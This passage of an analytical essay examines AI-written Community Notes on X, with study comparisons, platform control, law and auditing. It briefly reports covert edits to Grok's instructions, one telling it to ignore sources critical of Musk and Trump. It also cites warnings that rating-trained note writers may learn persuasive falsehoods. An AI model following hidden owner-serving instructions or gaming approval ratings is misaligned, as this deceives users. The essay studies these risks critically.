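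For example, suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The average rating is 0.3, nobody is unusually lenient, and a note needs a helpfulness of 0.4 to appear.

| | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average of all 100 ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Published? |
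| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Note liked across viewpoints | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the partisan favourite, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. It would win a simple vote, but much of its support comes from shared politics, so its helpfulness is low. The other note is equally popular on both sides, which only its helpfulness can explain.

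This rule can also keep a correct note off a post if one side dislikes it. In 2026, a rumour spread that one update to the vote count in Los Angeles's mayoral election contained no votes for the candidate Pratt. The county's records contradicted the rumour, and the US attorney in the city called it false. Community Notes still struggled with the claim, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

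### How AI writers joined

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that both AI models and people should write notes, but only people should rate them. They argued that trust in the programme depends on who judges the notes, not on who writes them. But they warned that models rewarded for helpful ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, and that too many notes could overwhelm the raters. Among other remedies, they suggested a debate in which one AI attacks a note and another defends it, to help raters find its flaws.

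X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, through an interface that lets outside developers' software submit notes. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned, and X lets them submit more notes if raters like their earlier ones. In November, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight bots were contributing about 10% of notes. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of the notes visible to readers, according to the news site Indicator.

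The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system determines when to submit a note. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of X's Grok model then research the post and either draft a note or decline. Other models reject drafts that look unhelpful, repeat a recent mistake or cite images that don't match the post.

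The table follows the posts in the largest list through this process over 28 days in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| Appeared in the list | 682,889 |
| Passed the first filter | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a note that raters approved | 946 |

The Community Writer therefore submitted no note on almost 99% of these posts, and raters approved a note on only about one in ten of the rest. Across all its lists, it wrote 52% of the notes X displayed that month, and its notes received 22% of the ratings.

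The AI note writer uses so few ratings partly because it deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but as a result raters formally reject few of its notes. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that it writes few bad ones.

AI writers seem to have added to human work more than they have replaced it. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with an approved note had no human-written proposal, while 30% had no AI-written one. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But Miller and colleagues built the system they are evaluating, and we can't tell from these figures how many notes people would have written if an AI hadn't already proposed one.

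### Notes that people and AI write together

In February 2026, X began testing collaborative notes (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). When an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts one. Contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether a new version would be a meaningful improvement.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes up to early May. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and suggestions that disputed a draft's main claim were among the most useful. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes earned a helpful rating, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone.

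A shortage of raters probably explains much of this. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it, but the median collaborative note had only five raters, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any version. Only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. The posts may also have been harder or more obscure, since 76.5% had no other kind of note.

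The contributors were mostly experienced users with more polarised views than other raters, and almost half of their suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Asking people to improve an AI's criticism therefore doesn't guarantee that a broad range of people will shape it.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

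X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and early notes collect more ratings. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score, because the algorithm pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero and it takes ratings to overcome the pull. In a simplified version, a note with n ratings and a true helpfulness of h scores

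h × n / (n + k)

where k is the strength of the pull. If k is 5, the popular note in the earlier example, with a helpfulness of 0.45, scores 0.41 after 51 ratings and 0.37 after 22. With a threshold of 0.4, X would display it in the first case but not in the second.

Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, adjusting for each rater's viewpoint and how generously they usually rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. For right-leaning raters, the estimated difference was only about 0.01, and in another version of the model, the most right-leaning raters appear to have preferred human notes.

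A note needs approval from both sides, so the small gain on the right limits how much the AI's popularity elsewhere can help it. The choice of sources may partly explain the political difference, though Li and Bakker didn't test this. The AI often cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes, while people most often cited other posts on X.

The second approach was to recalculate the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of AI notes would have qualified for display (2.4% compared with 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. In the other cases, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time, a small but real advantage.

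### Why other comparisons give different answers

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports much better results for AI writers. It covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. For notes on politics, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%.

The institute is an American think tank that supports free markets and limited government. Anyone can check its figures against X's public data, so its politics aren't a reason to dismiss them, but some of its measures favour the AI writers.

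One measure is the "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a final verdict. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. However, more than 70% of each kind had no verdict yet because they lacked enough ratings or support from both political sides. The institute estimates that if volunteers reviewed 7,040 of the AI notes without a verdict, about 6,200 would be rated helpful. This assumes that those notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict, but people may have ignored some of them because the posts didn't need a note.

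| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer's notes, and human notes on the posts it chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute: all AI writers and all human writers | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues: all AI writers and all human writers, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. AI writers start from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. In the R Street study, about 18% of the human notes were on posts that the writer considered not misleading, which AI writers can't cover. Li and Bakker's raw figures don't compare exactly the same posts either, because only about half of the posts their AI writer covered also had a human note, and those posts may have been more visible.

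How well AI notes compare with human notes also depends on which human writers are included. *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (Gong and Wu, 2026) ranks AI notes below those of expert contributors and above those of lay contributors, a difference that an average over all human writers hides. In June 2026, only 3.5% of active human writers met X's standard for "top writers", according to Miller and colleagues.

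Miller and colleagues also report that 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for top human writers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gong and Wu's ranking, because this share measures how efficiently a writer uses raters' attention. A writer that quickly deletes its unsuccessful notes will score well even if its best notes are no better than an expert's.

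### Helpful isn't the same as accurate

All of these comparisons measure whether raters found a note helpful. The AI writers' most common failing is writing notes that are accurate but not helpful. In the R Street study, when raters marked an AI note as not helpful, they said it wasn't needed 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there, and other AI notes fact-checked jokes.

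The developer who blogs as nathanpmyoung announced the first AI-written note on X in *World's First AI Community Note*. According to the R Street Institute, his first version produced too many bad notes, so he later added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. Bad notes like these are a kind of false alarm, and on X volunteers can stop them before the public sees them.

Raters can also find a note helpful when it is wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate. But that study predates X's AI writers, and experts did not check a sample of AI notes in the same way in any of the evaluations described here.

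The indirect evidence on accuracy is mildly reassuring. In Li and Bakker's study, critical ratings mentioned incorrect information about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%). The AI's sources also scored higher for factual reporting than those in human notes, though Li and Bakker could match only 58% of the AI's links to a rated website. A note can still misdescribe a good source, and a rater who doesn't open the link may not notice.

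This gap matters more as AI writers learn from the ratings. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful, and other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Learning from ratings should make the notes more accurate if raters can reliably spot errors, but otherwise it could produce the persuasive but wrong notes that Li and colleagues warned about. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people were very poor at noticing false claims in conversation. Raters have more time and a source to check, but someone still needs to measure how often they approve a false note.

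Even an unapproved note can mislead people. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. According to CJR, X never displayed the note publicly, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. The more drafts a system produces, the more chances there are for this to happen, whether people or AI write them.

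### Do the notes change what people believe or share?

Notes in general seem to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that estimated notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The second study also found that the odds of users deleting their misleading posts roughly doubled.

| Outcome | Notes in general | AI-written notes |
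| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters find them helpful | Measured | Measured, with results that depend on the comparison |
| They are factually accurate | 97% of a sample on COVID-19 vaccines | No independent check, only raters' comments and source quality |
| They reduce sharing | 46% fewer reposts after a note appears | Not measured separately |

If AI notes have much the same content as human notes, they should reduce sharing by a similar amount. But readers may react differently to different wording, and AI writers cover different posts. De and colleagues leave the effect of collaborative notes on engagement to future research. Reduced sharing also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since a person might still believe a post but not want to share it with a correction attached.

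Notes also have to arrive while people are still reading the post. When the Community Writer and another writer both covered a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. Among notes that received a verdict in the R Street study, the median wait was about six hours for both human-written and AI-written notes. Many AI writers also couldn't see posts until they were hours old. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it appeared in X's largest list, and ten hours old when it appeared in the smallest.

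In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), professional fact-checkers described community-based checking as promising because it can cover more claims than they can, but criticised its slow publication and uneven quality. Many AI-written notes also depend on professional fact-checkers' work, citing fact-checks by organisations such as Snopes and AFP.

### From public posts to private conversations

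A public post makes one or a few claims to many readers, so hundreds of strangers can help judge a note on it. A private conversation has only one listener, and Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders made dozens of checkable claims in each one. No panel of volunteers could review a critic's objections fast enough to help. Notes also respond to what a post says, so their record on X is little evidence of how well an AI would notice an omission, such as a broker never mentioning a better fund.

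Two findings probably do carry over. AI systems can write short, sourced criticism that people with different politics accept, although people on the right accept it less reliably. AI systems also tend to object unnecessarily, as the wardens did. This is less of a problem on X because its raters hide most of the unnecessary notes, while a warden's user sees every unnecessary objection.

A critique assistant could still reuse some of the raters' work. Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes when the same claim appears in a new post, and an assistant could do the same when a chatbot repeats a claim that has already circulated in public. It would have to match claims carefully, because Li and colleagues warn that attaching notes where people don't think they belong could undermine trust. Reused notes also couldn't help with a claim the persuader had invented for one listener.

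## Who decides what gets rebutted, and by which model?

Raters on X decide whether a note appears, but only after someone else has chosen the post, the model and the sources. Those choices can make an AI critic one-sided even if everything it writes is correct.

Suppose two parties each make 100 false claims. A critic examines 60 of the first party's and 20 of the second's, and catches 90% of those it examines. It therefore corrects the first party 54 times and the second 18 times. The critic is equally accurate about both, but a reader might conclude that the first party lies three times as often.

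### Who makes each decision

X and Meta describe their rules on their help pages, including Meta's *Community Notes*. Presser, then TikTok's head of operations, introduced the company's version, Footnotes, in *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok* (2025) and *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (2025). Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* adds some details about sources and algorithms.

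| Decision | X | Meta | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which posts to examine | Contributors choose, but X chooses the list for AI writers | Contributors choose, but Meta excludes ads, reels, stories and posts with limited audiences | Contributors choose among short videos |
| Who writes | Contributors, X's own AI and outside developers' AI | Contributors | Contributors |
| Which sources to use | The writer chooses, and AI writers must include a link | The writer chooses | The writer chooses, and must cite a website or another TikTok video |
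| What to display | Raters, through X's algorithm | Raters, through X's algorithm, if the note follows Meta's rules | Raters, through TikTok's algorithm, if the note follows TikTok's rules |
| Who can object | The post's author can request another review, and anyone can report a note | The post's author can request another review | Users can report a footnote |

X says that notes don't represent its views and that its staff can't edit them, but it influences AI-written notes before they are published. It gives outside AI writers the list of eligible posts, offers an automatic evaluation of their drafts and limits how many they can submit. Miller and colleagues describe further checks for valid links and harassment. These are reasonable defences against spam, but an outside AI writer can correct only the posts X offers it.

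X also owns the six AI writers that dominate the programme, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). That contrasts with Indicator's May 2026 description of fact-checking on X as increasingly in the hands of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

Meta's exclusion of ads from context notes leaves an important gap in protection against persuasion. An ad that makes a misleading claim can't receive a note, though Meta may still remove the ad under other rules. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it has a financial interest in whether ads can receive notes.

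Control of Footnotes has changed hands since TikTok announced the feature. In January 2026, TikTok's US operations moved to a joint venture. Silver Lake, an investor, says the venture is responsible for trust-and-safety policy and content moderation. In a May letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation of the algorithm. Outsiders also know little about which footnotes raters approve. When Indicator reviewed 100 proposed footnotes, it found no feed of approved ones, although X and Meta both provide such feeds for their own notes.

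### When the platform also owns the critic

X and Grok have the same owner. Grok drafts notes and also answers users who ask whether a post is true. The company therefore has an interest in how Grok treats the owner's posts, the company's competitors and Grok's own mistakes.

Two incidents in 2025 show how easily someone inside a company can change what a model says. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's developer, xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them, tighten its review of changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

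Both incidents happened before AI writers joined Community Notes, and neither shows that anyone has tampered with notes. But users noticed the first because Grok displayed its instructions, and the second because its answers were obviously out of place. An instruction to prefer certain news outlets could be much harder to notice.

Missing notes on a platform owner's posts can also look suspicious. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports an October 2026 study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false posts it had identified about the US midterm elections carried no note. At least four of the posts without notes were by Musk. X didn't respond to a request for comment.

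The missing notes on Musk's four posts aren't good evidence that X protected him. If each had the same 93.1% chance of going without a note as the other posts, there was about a 75% chance that none of the four would get one. Disagreement among raters or a shortage of ratings could explain the missing notes.

Human raters guard against a biased critic, but they don't review Grok's direct answers to users. Indicator suggests that Grok could make Community Notes redundant. Users who relied on Grok instead would lose that protection. A critic from another company would reduce the conflict of interest and might share fewer of the platform model's errors.

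### Can volunteers keep up with the machines?

By mid-2026, AI systems were writing about half of the notes X displayed. Keith Coleman, who runs the notes product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shows people value them. But only people can rate notes, and the programme was losing volunteers before AI writers arrived.

In 2025, Indicator published findings from a preprint on volunteer fatigue. Of the people who began writing notes on X in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who began in the second half of 2024. The share of notes that X displayed also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

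The researchers tested whether having a note published encourages people to keep writing them. They compared contributors whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose first note scored just below, since the notes were probably of similar quality. Publication made people about 5% more likely to write again.

That effect is too small to explain the falling retention. If having a note published raises a volunteer's chance of writing again by five percentage points, a five-point fall in the share of notes published would lower average retention by about a quarter of a point. Volunteers may have other reasons to leave, such as boredom or dislike of X, and AI notes may discourage them in ways this test didn't measure.

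AI writers may help with the shortage of ratings. The R Street Institute found that X needed 304 ratings for each AI note it displayed and 908 for each human note. This advantage depends on AI writers choosing suitable posts and not flooding raters with poor drafts.

A shrinking pool of raters would be a problem even if it could still process the notes. Since a note needs support from people with different viewpoints, a small group on one side could block notes by not rating them. AI writers that learn from ratings would also adapt to the raters who remained. And if fewer people wrote notes, coverage would depend more on the bots' topics and languages, which Indicator says already reflect how their developers set them up.

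### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how large platforms manage risks but does not tell them which claims to rebut. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Replacing fact-checkers with context notes could require such an assessment.

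Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense, and Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data. A platform can choose notes, fact-checkers or another method, but it must be able to defend its choice.

The Act gives users a right to an explanation and a complaints process when a platform removes their post or reduces its visibility. A note that leaves a post's reach unchanged probably doesn't trigger these rights. Whether the post's author can challenge the note would then depend on the platform's own rules.

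When the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, it said it would examine whether Community Notes, X's system of context notes, was effective against information manipulation in the EU. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, but that decision didn't settle whether Community Notes was effective.

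American law leaves platforms much freer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provides. This protection covers notes written by volunteers, and probably those written by an outside developer's AI. It may not cover notes written by the platform's own AI, because it excludes information the platform is even partly responsible for creating.

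The First Amendment also limits what a government can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make protected expressive choices when they select and arrange posts in feeds such as Facebook's. A law dictating which posts need a rebuttal would probably be challenged on the same grounds. But Justice Barrett suggested in a concurring opinion that the protection might be weaker when a company leaves such decisions to an AI system.

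The R Street Institute credits this freedom with making Community Notes possible, and opposes European-style rules. But American law doesn't require other platforms to be as open as X, and Meta and TikTok have disclosed less about their systems.

### Four ways to share control

A platform that runs its own critic can see every public post, respond quickly and put a correction directly beneath the claim. It can also be transparent. Miller and colleagues, for example, released the Community Writer's code and prompts under an open licence. The main weakness of a platform-run critic is the conflict of interest, and publishing the code doesn't stop the owner from changing the system later.

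**Professional fact-checkers** can investigate difficult claims and follow published standards, and one of their checks can cover many copies of a claim. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares two figures from Meta. Community Notes contributors in the US wrote more than 50,000 published notes in about a year and a half, while 49.34 million pieces of content in the EU carried fact-check labels in 2025 alone.

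The comparison exaggerates how much more work fact-checkers do, because automated systems label each copy of a claim that fact-checkers have checked once. It also compares different markets, and Mündges isn't neutral, because he coordinates a network of European fact-checkers. But it shows the value of reusing a correction.

Meta's choice of system also affects a misleading post's reach. In the US, a fact-checker's "false" rating used to reduce that reach, but a note doesn't. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there. The Oversight Board, a body Meta funds to review its moderation, objected that notes often rely on fact-checks (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*). Meta says it will replace fact-checking in each country once it is confident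 that notes work properly there (La Nación's *Meta comienza a probar el reemplazo de la verificación de datos*).

The main weakness of this arrangement, as the threat to the programme shows, is that fact-checkers can lose their funding when the platform changes its policy. They also can't check most claims themselves, and many people distrust them. Mark Zuckerberg said the American programme had led to "too much censorship", a charge that fact-checkers reject.

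*Fact-checking at a crossroads*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, draws on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers. It proposes that AI sort claims and help with drafts, volunteers handle simpler claims, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. The interviewees worried about invented sources and about models that misunderstand local politics, and wanted people to supervise AI-written notes.

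These interviews are useful evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show that the proposed system would work better. The fact-checkers also have an interest in keeping a role for themselves. Whoever designed the sorting model would gain a great deal of control over which claims counted as high-stakes.

Open access for outside writers lets people with specialist knowledge build critics that a platform wouldn't. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built one that looks for note requests about US elections. Several models select posts, draft corrections and check one another's work, and she approves each note before submitting it.

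The main weakness of letting outside developers' systems write corrections on X is that access doesn't guarantee influence. X controls which posts they can correct, and DiResta found that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still fail to win over raters. The developers can also hide how their systems work. CJR reported in 2025 that even X couldn't see their methods.

Users could choose their own AI critic. Someone buying a fund, for example, could use the same critic with every broker instead of relying on one supplied by the broker's company. This removes the conflict of interest a platform has when it supplies the critic, and it lets dissatisfied users switch critics. But the critic would need permission to read private conversations, and a chatbot's provider could refuse it access.

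Users may also choose critics that flatter them. Suppose a persuader makes 100 claims, and a user is inclined to believe 50 of them and doubt the rest. Ten claims in each group are false. A fair critic catches eight of the ten in each group. A flattering critic catches eight of the ten she doubts and none of the ten she is inclined to believe. She may like the flattering critic more and think it just as accurate, although it misses the false claims most likely to mislead her.

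It is unclear how common this would be. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people approved of answers that took their side only slightly more than balanced ones. This suggests that many would accept a fair critic, although approving of an answer isn't the same as choosing a critic. A sensible compromise would be to let people choose from several critics that had all passed the same independent test.

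### What outsiders would need for an audit

An auditor needs to see what a critic left alone as well as what it criticised. X's public notes and ratings are a good start, but the Community Writer's first filter rejected most of the posts in its largest list. An auditor would need the filter's decision on each post to tell whether it treated different topics and viewpoints alike.

Meta discloses much less. Poynter reported in April 2025 that Meta had published neither its algorithm nor its notes data. In September 2026, fact-checkers still complained that Meta had shown no evidence that its notes worked in the US (la diaria's *LatamChequea pide a Meta que no reemplace la verificación independiente*). Meta could also call almost any outcome a success because, as Mündges points out, it hasn't stated what share of notes it expects to publish, how quickly they should appear or what result would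 make it keep its fact-checkers.

Companies should also publish each critic's instructions, its model version and any lists of preferred or excluded sources, with a dated record of changes. The auditor should then test the running system, because an employee can change its instructions without updating the public copy, and even accurate instructions don't reveal biases the model learned in training.

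Error rates should cover both missed falsehoods and false alarms, separately for each topic and viewpoint. An overall figure can hide a large difference. A critic that catches 90% of one side's false claims and 70% of the other's has the same 80% average as one that treats them equally. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d between two groups, an auditor needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

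claims in each group, where p is the average detection rate. For a detection rate of 80%, that means about 250 false claims per side to detect a ten-point gap, and about 1,000 to detect a five-point one. The auditor would need as many true claims to compare false-alarm rates if those were similarly uncertain. The people who establish which claims are true should hold different political views, and the company shouldn't see the test claims in advance.

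Private critique assistants need a different kind of audit, since publishing customers' conversations would violate their privacy. Auditors could pose as customers and run scripted conversations with honest and dishonest persuaders. They could then repeat each conversation while expressing different political views, and check whether the assistant changed its objections to suit those views.
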